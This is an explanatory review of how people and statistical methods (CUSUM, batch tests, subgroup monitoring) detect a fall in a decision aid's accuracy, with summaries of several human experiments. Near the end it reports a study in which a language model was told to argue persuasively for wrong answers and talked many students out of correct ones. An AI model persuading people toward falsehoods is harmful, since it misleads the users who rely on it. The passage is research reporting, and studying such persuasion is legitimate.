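Feedback can also be prompt but uninformative. In the bread experiment, daily demand ranged from 450 to 550 loaves for some participants and from 50 to 950 for others. With the wider range, a good order often looked like a mistake by the end of the day. These participants trusted the AI less at the end (3.82 out of 7, against 4.82) but followed it more often (in 48% of rounds, against 38%). An experiment with little random variation could therefore be a poor guide to how people use decision aids in a business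 where outcomes vary widely by chance.

The oil game has 75 rounds. A controller who uses a forecast once a month would take more than six years to make that many decisions, and would probably not remember the early ones. Compared with her job, the experiment makes a change in the aid's accuracy too easy to notice, because it provides so much evidence in a short time. A busy loan officer might make 75 decisions in a week, so an experiment could give her less evidence than her job does. Her habits are also harder to reproduce in a laboratory. Someone who has followed an aid every day for three years may be slower to give it up than someone who first used it twenty minutes ago, in which case experiments overestimate how readily people adjust.

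**Incentives and accountability.** Participants in the bread experiment earned $4.90 on average, including a fixed $2.75. Following the AI every time would have raised profits by about 3% when demand was steady and 27% when it was erratic. Even if the other $2.15 had depended entirely on profit, participants would have gained only about 6 cents with steady demand and 58 cents with erratic demand. People with so little at stake may not bother to check an aid. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) put participants under pressure just by presenting their payment differently, and those participants relied on the AI more appropriately. Low stakes therefore probably make people look more careless than they would be at work.

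Accountability can increase over-reliance on a decision aid, because an employee who has to justify every departure from the aid may find it safer to follow a bad recommendation. An experiment in which participants don't answer to a manager would therefore underestimate over-reliance in business use.

**Expertise.** Many participants are students or online workers, and Solans and colleagues designed a game that needs no experience. An experienced controller knows roughly what overhead should be, so a forecast can look wrong to her before the accounts arrive. Experiments with novices probably underestimate how often experienced users notice bad forecasts, and those users may also be better at correcting them. In *Decision-aids for non-expert decision makers* (2020), users recognised that an aid was biased and agreed with it less, but did not adjust for the bias in their own performance.

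Researchers can recruit professionals for these experiments. Parkes (2017) gave an aid for insolvency decisions to 65 novices and 65 experienced practitioners, and found that expertise affected reliance on the aid by changing how difficult the task seemed. Such an experiment could also include a fall in the aid's accuracy, although busy practitioners are harder to recruit than students.

A participant in the bread shop or oil game experiment has one aid to watch. A finance department may use separate aids to forecast sales, costs, late payments and cash, and an employee who uses them all has less time to check each one. In this respect, the experiments probably overstate how well employees notice changes in accuracy. But when two aids forecast the same thing, a user can tell from a growing gap between their forecasts that at least one has become less accurate.

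### Experiments in which accuracy does change

By the early 1990s, human-factors researchers were running experiments in which the reliability of automation changed over time. Lee and Moray (1992) introduced faults into a simulated pasteurisation plant while participants were operating it, and tracked their trust and their use of the automatic controls. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave some participants an automated engine monitor that alternated between higher and lower reliability every ten minutes, and gave others one whose reliability stayed constant. Participants also had other flight tasks to do, so their attention was divided, as it often is in an office.

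These experiments apply only partly to business advice. Their participants could see from the display when something had gone wrong with the plant or the engine, whereas a controller who relies on a bad forecast sees no sign of a problem until the accounts close. *An Examination of Decision Aid Reliance in a Dynamic Environment* describes the overhead experiment, in which accounting researchers also studied changing conditions.

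Liu cites later work on how teams of people and machines recover from automation failures, and argues that researchers have paid less attention to the individual who receives advice. To test a new measure of how well such people cope, Liu used data from five public studies with 1,074 participants in total. Only the chess experiment included a lasting fall in the AI's accuracy, and it recorded only ten decisions per participant after the fall. In the art and dermatology studies, wrong recommendations were scattered among right ones. Liu chose the five studies to test the measure, so they are not a representative sample of the field.

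The claim does hold for the narrower case of a small, unannounced fall in the accuracy of an aid that someone has used at work for months and whose mistakes come to light slowly. The fixed-accuracy experiments do not test this case, the automation experiments give different feedback, and the field study of analysts has no credible data. A fall in accuracy is easier to notice in the laboratory, where feedback is prompt, changes are large and people use a single aid. If people miss one there, a controller who sees twelve outcomes a year will probably miss it too, unless her knowledge of the factory leads her to expect it.

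## How many outcomes it takes to detect a fall in accuracy

An aid that is 90% accurate gives wrong advice about one time in ten, so a user who has just seen three errors may only have been unlucky. To find out whether the aid has become less accurate, she has to compare its errors with the number she would expect if it were still 90% accurate. The number of outcomes she needs depends mainly on the size of the fall and on how many false alarms she will accept.

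### Why a few errors prove little

Suppose a lender's aid is right 90% of the time, and an error on one application doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. In 100 decisions the aid makes 10 errors on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number of errors typically is from that average, is the square root of 100 × 0.9 × 0.1, which is 3. About three in four batches of 100 decisions will contain between 7 and 13 errors.

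Suppose the lender investigates whenever a batch contains 15 or more errors. While the aid is still 90% accurate, about 7% of batches will set off a false alarm. If accuracy falls to 85%, the average rises to 15 errors per batch, and the rule detects the fall in only about 54% of batches. It detects a fall to 80% in about 92% of batches.

Raising the limit to 17 errors reduces false alarms to about 2% of batches, but the chance of detecting a fall in accuracy to 85% drops to 33%. To improve both rates, the lender needs more outcomes. If it waits for 400 decisions and investigates at 50 errors, it has a 6% chance of a false alarm and a 93% chance of detecting the fall to 85%. At 50 resolved decisions a month, though, each batch takes eight months to fill.

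### The cumulative sum procedure

Testing in batches also wastes evidence, because if accuracy falls halfway through a batch, the outcomes from before the fall dilute the evidence of it. The cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by updating a running total after every outcome.

The lender might use it to test whether accuracy is still 90% or has fallen to 80%. An error is twice as likely at 80% accuracy as at 90% (a 20% chance against 10%), while a correct answer is slightly less likely (80% against 90%). The CUSUM scores each outcome by the natural logarithm of that ratio, so that the lender can add up the evidence instead of multiplying it. An error scores ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693, and a correct answer scores ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118. Hospitals use the same kind of score to monitor surgeons, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected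 cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. After each outcome, add 0.693 if the aid was wrong or subtract 0.118 if it was right.
3. If the total is now below zero, set it back to zero.
4. If the total has reached a chosen threshold, raise the alarm.

The third step keeps an aid's past good performance from delaying an alarm. Without it, 200 outcomes at 90% accuracy would take the total to about −7 on average, and if the aid then got worse, the total would have to rise all the way back before anyone was alerted.

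Here is an invented run of 16 outcomes, with a threshold of 2:

| Outcome | Aid's advice | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | right | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.693 |
| 4–9 | right | 0 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.693 |
| 11 | right | 0.575 |
| 12 | wrong | 1.269 |
| 13–14 | right | 1.033 |
| 15 | wrong | 1.726 |
| 16 | wrong | 2.419 (alarm) |

Six correct answers are enough to cancel the isolated error at outcome 3. The later errors come too close together to be cancelled, and four of them in seven outcomes raise the alarm. The alarm may still be false, because with a threshold as low as 2, an aid that stays 90% accurate will set one off about once every 180 outcomes.

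A running total can detect a change much sooner, though how much sooner depends on the data. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* simulated how long different charts take to detect a medical practice that orders too many unnecessary bone scans. On average, a chart that used each quarter's results alone took 23 quarters, a CUSUM took 6.7, and a chart that averages past results but gives recent ones more weight took 5.5.

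### Detection delay

After a fall to 80%, a fifth of outcomes add 0.693 to the total and the rest subtract 0.118. On average the total therefore rises by 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or 0.0444, per outcome. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new accuracy and the old one, and it measures how much evidence of the change a single outcome provides. If p is the error rate before the fall and q the error rate after it, the divergence D is:

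D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For a fall from 90% to 85%, D is only 0.0122. Halving the size of the fall cuts the evidence each outcome provides to little more than a quarter.

The other quantity that matters is the average run length, the average number of outcomes before a false alarm while the aid remains as accurate as ever. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give a first-order approximation for a CUSUM tuned to the fall that actually occurs:

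detection delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) interprets the logarithm of the run length in the formula as the amount of evidence the user requires before raising an alarm, and D as the amount each outcome provides.

Suppose the lender can tolerate one false alarm every 1,000 outcomes, or one every 20 months at 50 outcomes a month. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% then takes about 156 outcomes to detect, or just over three months, and a fall to 85% takes about 565, or more than eleven months.

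These are approximations, and rather pessimistic ones. The formula becomes accurate only for very long run lengths. It corresponds to a threshold of 6.9, at which false alarms would actually be more than 30,000 outcomes apart. The lender asked for only 1,000, so it can lower the threshold and detect the fall sooner. Estimating the CUSUM's behaviour more directly, without the formula, gives these averages:

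| Threshold | Outcomes between false alarms at 90% accuracy | Outcomes to detect a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 180 | about 32 |
| 3.5 | about 1,000 | about 63 |
| 6.9 | over 30,000 | about 140 |

With a false alarm about every 1,000 outcomes, the lender detects a fall in accuracy to 80% after about 63 outcomes, or five to six weeks. A separate CUSUM tuned to detect a fall to 85%, with the same false alarm rate, takes about 140 outcomes, or nearly three months. The formula is still a good guide to why small falls take much longer to detect than large ones.

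No method that uses only the outcomes can do much better than a CUSUM. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) showed that, as the permitted run length grows, no other rule with equally rare false alarms has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay. According to Xie and colleagues, later researchers proved that a slightly modified CUSUM is the best possible by this standard at any run length. A loan officer who judges the aid from memory will usually need more outcomes than a CUSUM does. She can detect the fall sooner only if she knows something besides the outcomes, such as that the lender has just started advertising to a new kind of customer.

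A numerical forecast can provide more evidence per outcome, because the user sees the size of each error. In the earlier example, the controller's overhead normally strays £40,000 either side of the forecast, and her forecasts become £60,000 too low. If £40,000 is the standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, D is half the square of 60/40, or 1.125, about 25 times its value for the lender's fall to 80%. If she accepts one false alarm in ten years, she should detect the change in about four months. She would need well over a year if the forecasts became only £20,000 too low.

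### Speed against false alarms

Any rule that detects a real fall sooner from the same outcomes is also more likely to raise a false alarm. Xie and colleagues illustrate this using simulated data with a small shift in the average after 500 observations. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raises the alarm 60 observations after the shift. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112, before the shift.

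Users can often avoid many false alarms by raising the threshold, with a modest increase in delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the run length grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. In the lender's case, raising the threshold from 2 to 3.5 makes false alarms between five and six times rarer but only doubles the delay.

Whether that is worth doing depends on what errors and investigations cost. Suppose each extra wrong decision costs the lender £500. After accuracy falls by ten percentage points, each decision made before the alarm costs the lender an extra £50 on average, so waiting for 31 more outcomes at the higher threshold costs about £1,550 each time the aid gets worse. At 600 decisions a year, the higher threshold also prevents about 2.7 false alarms a year. If each takes £2,000 of staff time to investigate,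 the higher threshold saves about £5,400 a year. The lower threshold would pay for itself only if the aid's accuracy fell by this much at least four times a year.

All of these calculations assume that errors are independent, but they often aren't. A factory closure, for example, can make dozens of borrowers in one town default in the same month. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) set their detectors to raise a false alarm in 5% of runs on shuffled electricity and airline records. On the same records in their original order, with no fault added, the detectors raised alarms in 68% to 99% of runs. They attribute part of this increase to dependence between neighbouring cases and the rest to real changes in the data. A threshold calculated by assuming independence may therefore produce far more alarms in practice than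 expected.

### Falls confined to one group

Average accuracy across all customers can hide a severe fall among a few of them. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) simulated loan applications in which the correct decisions changed for just one group of applicants. In one example, the model's accuracy fell to zero within a group that made up 2% of the total, while its overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The researchers tested four standard detection methods on groups of different sizes. All four worked almost perfectly when the group made up about 10% of the data or more, but none was satisfactory for much smaller groups, even with 200,000 cases in each run.

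A fall in accuracy for one group is much easier to detect when the lender counts that group's errors separately. Suppose one applicant in ten is self-employed, and the aid's accuracy for them falls from 90% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, which the rule of 15 errors in 100 detects only about half the time. Those 100 decisions include about ten self-employed applicants, among whom the average number of errors rises from one to six. A lender that investigates after four or more errors among the ten will detect the fall about 95% of the time, with false alarms in only about 1% of batches.

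But the lender has to check the right group, and it rarely knows in advance which one that is. If it applies this rule to ten groups of ten applicants each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a batch rises to about 12%. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2024) monitors every combination of characteristics that is common enough in the training data, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector. Its method reports a change if any group crosses its limit, so the limit has to be stricter when there are many groups.

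Very small groups also provide few outcomes to check. If 2% of applicants belong to a group and the lender resolves 50 decisions a month, a given month has a 36% chance of including nobody from that group. The lender would have to wait about three months to be 95% sure of seeing even one.

### Late outcomes

The detection delays given so far start when outcomes begin to reflect the fall. If a lender has to wait twelve months for every outcome, the first evidence of a fall in January arrives the following January, and the CUSUM then takes another five or six weeks to detect a fall to 80%. By then the lender has made about 660 decisions with the less accurate aid, of which about 66 are wrong because of the fall. A better statistical test could shorten only those last five or six weeks.

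*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a similar problem in a simulated model that makes 300 predictions a day. When outcomes were available immediately, the detector reacted soon after the model began to deteriorate. When they arrived a week late, it reacted noticeably later. With delays of months to years, which the paper describes as realistic for mental-health outcomes, it did not react before the simulation ended.

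Outcomes that arrive late can still show accurately how a model performed in the period they describe. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria, outcomes arrived about 25 cases late. The delay changed measured recall, the share of truly bad cases that a model flags, by less than one percentage point on average.

More serious trouble can arise when good and bad outcomes take different lengths of time to appear. A borrower can default in the third month, but a lender cannot be sure that she will repay a three-year loan until the three years are up. Suppose a lender follows the aid's advice and approves 100 loans, of which five will eventually default. After six months, two have defaulted and none has been fully repaid. If the lender counts only the resolved loans, the aid's advice looks wrong every time. The lender could instead compare these loans with earlier ones at the same age. If two in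 100 usually default within six months, nothing seems to have changed.

### Outcomes seen only for some decisions

Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether the applicants a lender refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017, and notes that medical researchers had studied a closely related problem for much longer. Doctors often order a definitive test only for patients they suspect of being ill, so they don't learn how many of the others were ill.

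In the invented example below, a lender follows its aid's recommendations on 1,000 applications before a change in the business and 1,000 after it. The change is that many people with irregular incomes have become reliable borrowers. The aid still recommends refusing them.

| | Right among 700 approved | Right among 300 refused | True accuracy | Accuracy the lender can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
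| Before the change | 665 | 225 | 89% | 95% |
| After the change | 665 | 105 | 77% | 95% |

True accuracy has fallen by 12 percentage points, but the lender's figures have not changed. Of every thousand applicants, the lender now rejects 195 who would have repaid, up from 75. It cannot detect this from the repayment records of approved borrowers, however many it collects.

The missing outcomes can also make an aid look worse than it is. Before the change, 260 of the 1,000 applicants defaulted or would have defaulted if approved, and the aid recommended refusing 225 of them, so its recall was 87%. But the lender can see only the 35 defaulters whom the aid recommended approving, so it would measure the aid's recall as zero.

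Prati and de Faria found a less extreme version of this error in simulations that hid the outcomes of all but a random tenth of flagged cases. Measured recall was 43 percentage points too low, and delaying the outcomes as well barely changed the average bias. When they hid outcomes in the same way for real card transactions, measured recall was again about 43 points too low, while measured specificity, the share of honest transactions that the model correctly passes, was 22 points too high.

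The bias changes when lenders change whom they approve. If a lender starts approving only its safest applicants, fewer of its loans will default, and the aid's measured accuracy may rise even as its advice gets worse. A constant bias would matter less to a user who only wants to detect a fall, because the user could compare one month's figure with the last.

Loan officers reveal a few of the missing outcomes when they overrule the aid. Suppose an officer approves 20 applicants whom the aid recommended refusing, and 16 of them repay. The aid was wrong about those 16, but the officer probably chose the most promising of the refused applicants, so the result is weak evidence about the others. Lenders also estimate the missing outcomes from the applicants they approved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this practice, which is called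 reject inference. The estimates can be wrong if refused applicants differ from approved ones in ways the lender has not recorded. A lender can check the estimates only by finding out what happens to some of the applicants it would normally refuse.

### Outcomes altered by acting on the forecast

People use forecasts to change what happens, and this can make a good forecast look wrong. Hospitals use models to predict which patients will have to return within 30 days of going home. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that clinicians who trust such a model tend to follow up with the patients it rates as high-risk. If the follow-up works, some of those patients stay well, and the prediction that they would return counts as an error.

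The same thing can happen in an accounts department. Suppose an aid flags 100 invoices that it expects customers to pay late, and 70 of them would be late if nobody acted. Staff phone all 100 customers, and 40 of the 70 pay on time as a result. Only 30 invoices are late, so the aid's flags seem to be 30% right when they were 70% right. By the next quarter the aid has got worse, and only 50 of its 100 flagged invoices would be late without a call. But the department is short of staff and phones nobody, so all 50 are late. The records show the share of correct flags rising from 30% to 50%, when it really fell from 70% to 50%.

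Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. If a controller sets the factory's overhead budget at the aid's forecast of £500,000, managers may spend the full amount even though £450,000 would have been enough. The accounts then match the forecast almost exactly, and the controller sees no error to investigate.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) examines when an analyst can safely ignore such effects. One case is when treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics would have fared equally well without treatment, so the untreated can stand in for the treated. Another is when the bias stays constant over time. The accounts department doesn't meet the second condition, because it stopped phoning customers in the same quarter that the aid got worse. It could try to rely on the first by checking only the flagged customers whom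 nobody phoned, but there are none in a quarter when staff phone every flagged customer.

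## Whether people notice that an aid has become less accurate

A CUSUM works only if somebody records every outcome and keeps the running total. Most users of decision aids do neither. They see a mistake, perhaps remember it, and form an impression of whether mistakes have become more common. Several experiments have tested how accurate these impressions are.

### People looking for a small fall

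Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed data from an experiment in which 60 people inspected pictures of smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. Each person completed 12 scenarios. Each scenario began with a training phase, usually of 60 trials, in which the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. In the next 100 trials, its accuracy either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, and participants were not shown any notice of the change. They checked each of the aid's verdicts and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its accuracy had fallen permanently.

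The researchers calculated how far an aid's accuracy would have to fall for a typical participant to have a 50% chance of having pressed the button. After 100 trials, the required fall was 2.5 percentage points for an aid that started at 75% accuracy and 4.6 points for one that started at 90%. We can't safely conclude from these figures that people are very good at noticing small falls, or that they are better at it when the aid was less accurate to begin with.

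The table shows the chance that a typical participant had reported a fall in the aid's accuracy by a given trial, calculated from Tan and colleagues' published coefficients.

| Starting accuracy | Actual fall | By trial 20 | By trial 60 | By trial 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | none | 2% | 14% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 5% | 40% | 68% |
| 75% | 10 points | 14% | 73% | 91% |
| 90% | none | 1% | 4% | 9% |
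| 90% | 5 points | 3% | 28% | 55% |
| 90% | 10 points | 14% | 79% | 94% |

A typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a fall that had not happened with the 75% aid, and a 9% chance with the 90% aid. The threshold is the size of fall that would be reported 50% of the time, so a real fall had to raise the chance of a report by only 19 points with the 75% aid, compared with 41 points with the 90% aid. The lower threshold for the 75% aid therefore partly reflects how ready people were to press the button. That threshold, 2.5 points, comes from a curve fitted to falls of 0, 5 and 10 points, so no participant faced a fall of that size. Nobody could reliably detect one, because it adds only two or three errors in 100 trials, and an unchanged 75% aid already makes 25, give or take about four, if errors occur at random.

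Participants were better at distinguishing a worse aid from an unchanged one when the aid had started at 90% accuracy than when it had started at 75%. A 5-point fall multiplied the odds of a report by about 13 for the 90% aid and by about 5 for the 75% aid. The fall is also statistically easier to detect for the 90% aid. By the formula for D in the previous section, each outcome provides about twice as much evidence of a fall from 90% to 85% as of a fall from 75% to 70%.

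The published thresholds for the first 20 trials are 18.2 points for the 75% aid and 15.7 points for the 90% aid. Both are extrapolations, because they are well beyond the largest fall in the experiment. The data show only that few people had reported a change by the end of those trials, even when accuracy had fallen by 10 points.

The lender's rule of investigating after 15 or more errors in 100 detects a fall from 90% to 85% about 54% of the time, with false alarms in 7% of batches. The typical participant did almost exactly as well, with 55% detection and 9% false alarms. This is surprising, because the rule has two advantages. It uses the true starting accuracy, which participants had to estimate from about 60 trials. An estimate from 60 random trials is typically off by about four points. The rule is also applied only once, at the end, whereas participants could press the button after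 any trial and so had 100 opportunities to raise a false alarm. A CUSUM is also checked after every outcome, and with a similar rate of false alarms it takes about 140 outcomes on average to detect this fall, which is longer than the whole session.

Tan and colleagues do not make clear whether they fixed the number of errors in advance or let it vary by chance. If the software gave an unchanged aid exactly 10 errors in 100 trials and a worse one exactly 15, anyone who counted carefully to the end would be right every time.

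Participants also differed widely, which the figures for the "typical" participant do not show. According to the fitted model, someone one standard deviation more ready than average to press the button would detect the 5-point fall from 90% in 89% of cases, but would raise a false alarm in 39% of scenarios with no fall. For someone one standard deviation less ready than average, the figures are 16% and 1%. Averaged over everyone, they are roughly 53% and 18%. A counting rule with the same 18% false-alarm rate would detect about 73% of these falls, so the participants as a group did clearly worse than the rule.

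Participants did no better than this even though conditions were favourable. The experimenters had told them to watch for a fall in accuracy, and one occurred in two thirds of the scenarios, so they had good reason to expect it. They could also check every verdict immediately. A controller at work has no particular reason to expect a forecast to become less accurate in any given month. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people dismiss early errors as chance, which would make a decline hardest to notice in an aid they have long trusted.

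### Deciding after too few observations

People can also judge an aid's accuracy much too soon. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students watched a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins. At first, the robot put 25%, 50% or 75% of the objects in the correct bin. Each student pressed a button when she felt she knew how accurate it was. From then on, its accuracy was higher, lower or the same, and she had to say which. Any change was 25 or 50 percentage points.

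These changes were several times larger than those in the scratch experiment, but students identified them poorly. They were right in 67% of cases when accuracy changed by 50 points and in 48% when it changed by 25. When accuracy had not changed, they were right in only 36% of cases, little better than picking one of the three answers at random, and in almost two thirds of cases they reported a change.

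The students typically gave their final answer after watching the robot sort five to seven objects. Furuya and colleagues calculate that the students should have done better just by counting correctly sorted objects. If a robot improves from 50% to 75% accuracy, treating four or more correct objects out of six as a sign of improvement would detect the change 83% of the time, but students were right in only 50% of such cases.

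That comparison is unfair to the students because it ignores false alarms. A robot that stayed at 50% would also get four or more out of six right 34% of the time. The benchmark for a fall from 75% to 50% produces even more false alarms. It counts five or fewer correct out of seven as a fall, which identifies 94% of real falls but also wrongly identifies a fall 56% of the time when the robot hasn't changed. No rule could have both detected real changes and avoided false alarms reliably with so few observations, so the students' main mistake was probably to stop watching the robot.

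The students did not watch noticeably longer when the change was small, although a small change takes far more evidence to detect. Students who watched longer were right more often, but with 20 people this may only mean that conscientious students both watched longer and judged more accurately.

In the scratch experiment, by contrast, hardly anyone pressed the button in the first 20 trials. The procedures probably explain much of the difference. Furuya's students had to answer before they could move on, they had 37 trials, and each object took four seconds. Tan's participants could let a scenario run to its end without pressing anything. Office work is more like the scratch experiment in this respect, because nobody regularly asks a loan officer whether the credit aid has become less accurate, and if she says nothing, she keeps using it.

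### How people learn an aid's accuracy from experience

People who watch an aid at work keep a rough estimate of how often it is right. Tan and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which people revised their judgement of an automated system from experience, but their judgement often lagged behind the system's true accuracy.

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with the delta rule. After each outcome, the person moves her estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards what she has just seen:

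new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a user's estimate is 90% and α is 0.1. One error lowers it to 81%, and about six correct answers in a row bring it back. Each new outcome reduces the weight of older ones, but never to zero.

A user with a high learning rate (α) adjusts quickly to a real fall in accuracy but is also easily misled by chance. If accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, the estimate of a user with an α of 0.1 will, on average, have moved halfway to the new figure after seven outcomes. But while the aid is still 90% accurate, her estimate is typically off by about seven points, so she often believes that accuracy has fallen when it has not. With an α of 0.02, the estimate is typically off by only about three points, but moving halfway takes 34 outcomes. A user who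 sees one outcome a month would therefore need seven months to move halfway at the higher learning rate and almost three years at the lower one.

In a more elaborate version of the rule, the person keeps two estimates, one with each learning rate. She normally uses the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than some threshold. This lets her ignore a single error but respond quickly to a large fall in accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, the gap between the estimates grows to about 27 points on average. If it falls only to 80%, the average gap never exceeds about five points, which is less than the fast estimate varies by chance. She would therefore detect the large fall within a dozen or so outcomes, but the small one only slowly.

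The property of the estimate that an experimenter measures also matters. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) distinguishes sensitivity from calibration. A sensitive user gives higher estimates for more accurate aids, and a calibrated user gives estimates that match the aid's actual accuracy. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier studies in which people often underestimated the accuracy of imperfect aids, perhaps because they expected machines to be perfect and so judged each error harshly. A user whose estimates are always ten percentage points too low is poorly calibrated and may rely too little on the aid while it is accurate. She can still notice a decline, because her estimate falls when the aid's accuracy does.

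### When people react too little and when too much

Tan's participants were slow to press the button for the 90% aid and more willing to press it for the 75% aid. Furuya's students often saw changes that had not happened. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) offers a theory of when people will miss real changes and when they will see false ones.

Their experiments used two urns. The red urn contains mostly red balls and the blue urn mostly blue ones. A computer starts by drawing from the red urn. Before each draw there is a small, fixed chance that it switches to the blue urn, and it never switches back. Participants see the balls one at a time and judge how likely it is that the computer has switched. Drawing from the blue urn corresponds to using an aid after its accuracy has fallen, and each blue ball corresponds to an error.

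The right answer depends on the balls drawn, how different the urns are, and the chance of a switch. A single ball provides more information when the urns differ more. In Massey and Wu's example, the red urn has 60% red balls, the blue urn has 40%, and there is a 2% chance of switching before each draw. If the first ball is blue, the probability that the computer has switched is only 3%. If the urns were instead 90% and 10% red and the chance of switching were 20%, the same blue ball would make the probability 69%.

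Massey and Wu's system neglect hypothesis is that people react mainly to the balls they see and too little to the system that produces them. Somebody who answers 30% in both games gives ten times the right figure in the first and less than half the right figure in the second. The hypothesis therefore predicts the most overreaction where signals are noisy and change is rare, and the most underreaction where signals are precise and change is common. This prediction is relative, so people could overreact in every condition and still fit it if they overreacted most in the noisy, stable games.

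In the first experiment in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, forty people at the University of Chicago estimated the probability of a switch. Massey and Wu had advertised for people comfortable with probability, and the typical participant had taken three university courses in mathematics or statistics. Massey and Wu ran a second experiment to rule out random error in people's answers as the explanation, and a third in which participants predicted the next ball instead of stating a probability. All three experiments produced the predicted pattern, with people taking some account of the system but not enough.

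A yes/no aid that rarely gets worse is a noisy, stable system. Suppose a credit aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% about once in every 1,000 decisions. If the aid has been working properly and then makes three errors in a row, the probability that its accuracy has fallen is only 1.4%. Three consecutive errors are rare for a good aid, but a fall in accuracy is rare too, and each error is only twice as likely after the fall as before it. A loan officer who abandons the aid at this point is almost certainly giving up good advice.

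An overhead forecast in a business that keeps changing is a precise, unstable system. If the forecast is normally within £2,000 and the factory changes its production process a couple of times a year, a single shortfall of £18,000 is nearly conclusive evidence that the forecast has become less accurate. The theory predicts that a controller will under-react, perhaps by waiting another month or two to be sure. She would do better to act on the first bad month, unlike the officer, who should wait.

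Massey and Wu mention two companies that misjudged a change. Xerox moved resources into X-ray chip-making in the late 1980s because Japanese manufacturers were doing so, but the industry did not follow. Schwinn, an American bicycle maker, dismissed mountain bikes as a fad. Massey and Wu warn against reading much into such stories, since anyone can identify the right response afterwards.

The results of the scratch experiment fit the theory fairly well. When an aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, errors become 1.5 times as likely, but a fall from 75% to 70% makes them only 1.2 times as likely. The signals from the 75% aid are therefore noisier, and that aid also led to more than three times as many false alarms. However, Tan and colleagues did not set out to test system neglect, and an uncertain memory of the training phase could have had the same effect.

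Massey and Wu told their participants how the urns differed and how often a switch occurred. Business users such as loan officers almost never know how often aids like theirs deteriorate, or by how much, so they could not calculate the correct probability even if they wanted to.

### What happens without feedback

People could see the evidence in all these experiments, but Jones and colleagues tested what happens when they cannot. In their third experiment, 420 students answered reasoning questions and then received advice on five of them. About half of the students received this advice in conversation with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with the others. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the rest never did. In the fifth conversation,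 the model always argued for a wrong answer, on the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

| Adviser's record over four conversations | Students who had feedback | Students who had none |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, the adviser's record made a difference of 46 points. Without feedback, the consistently wrong adviser was slightly more persuasive, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

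The 67% who gave in had correctly learned that the adviser was reliable, and then gave up a right answer on its advice. The fifth conversation was in effect a sudden fall in accuracy. Feedback from the earlier, reliable period seems to have made students more vulnerable to it, since only 38% of those without feedback gave in. Feedback can protect users only after it includes some of the new mistakes. Each adviser's accuracy was constant over the first four conversations and the session ended after the fifth, so the experiment does not show how many mistakes the 67% would have needed to see to notice the change.

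The first experiment, in which all students received feedback, offers some evidence. When a consistently wrong adviser disagreed with students, it persuaded 56% of them in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For an adviser that was right half the time, the share fell from 77% to 54%. Students trusted an unfamiliar adviser considerably at first, then trusted it less as it made errors. However, an adviser that is wrong all four times is an extreme case.

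Without feedback, students often resisted bad advice. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, the language model persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when it was right, but only 48% when it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted wrong advice were no more sceptical of the model in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable. A loan officer may likewise repeatedly overrule odd recommendations without deciding that the aid has a problem.

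Students' ratings of the advisers also show that, without feedback, they could tell when an adviser had been wrong but not how often. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, they rated how often the adviser had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the adviser that had been right throughout the first four conversations, and 4.0 both for the one that had been wrong half the time and for the one that had been wrong every time. When students in the first experiment received feedback, the average ratings were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6, respectively.

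Jones and colleagues instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible, even when arguing for a falsehood, and the students earned nothing for correct answers. An outdated business aid isn't designed to persuade, so its users may be less likely to accept its errors, though they also have fewer clues to those errors.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

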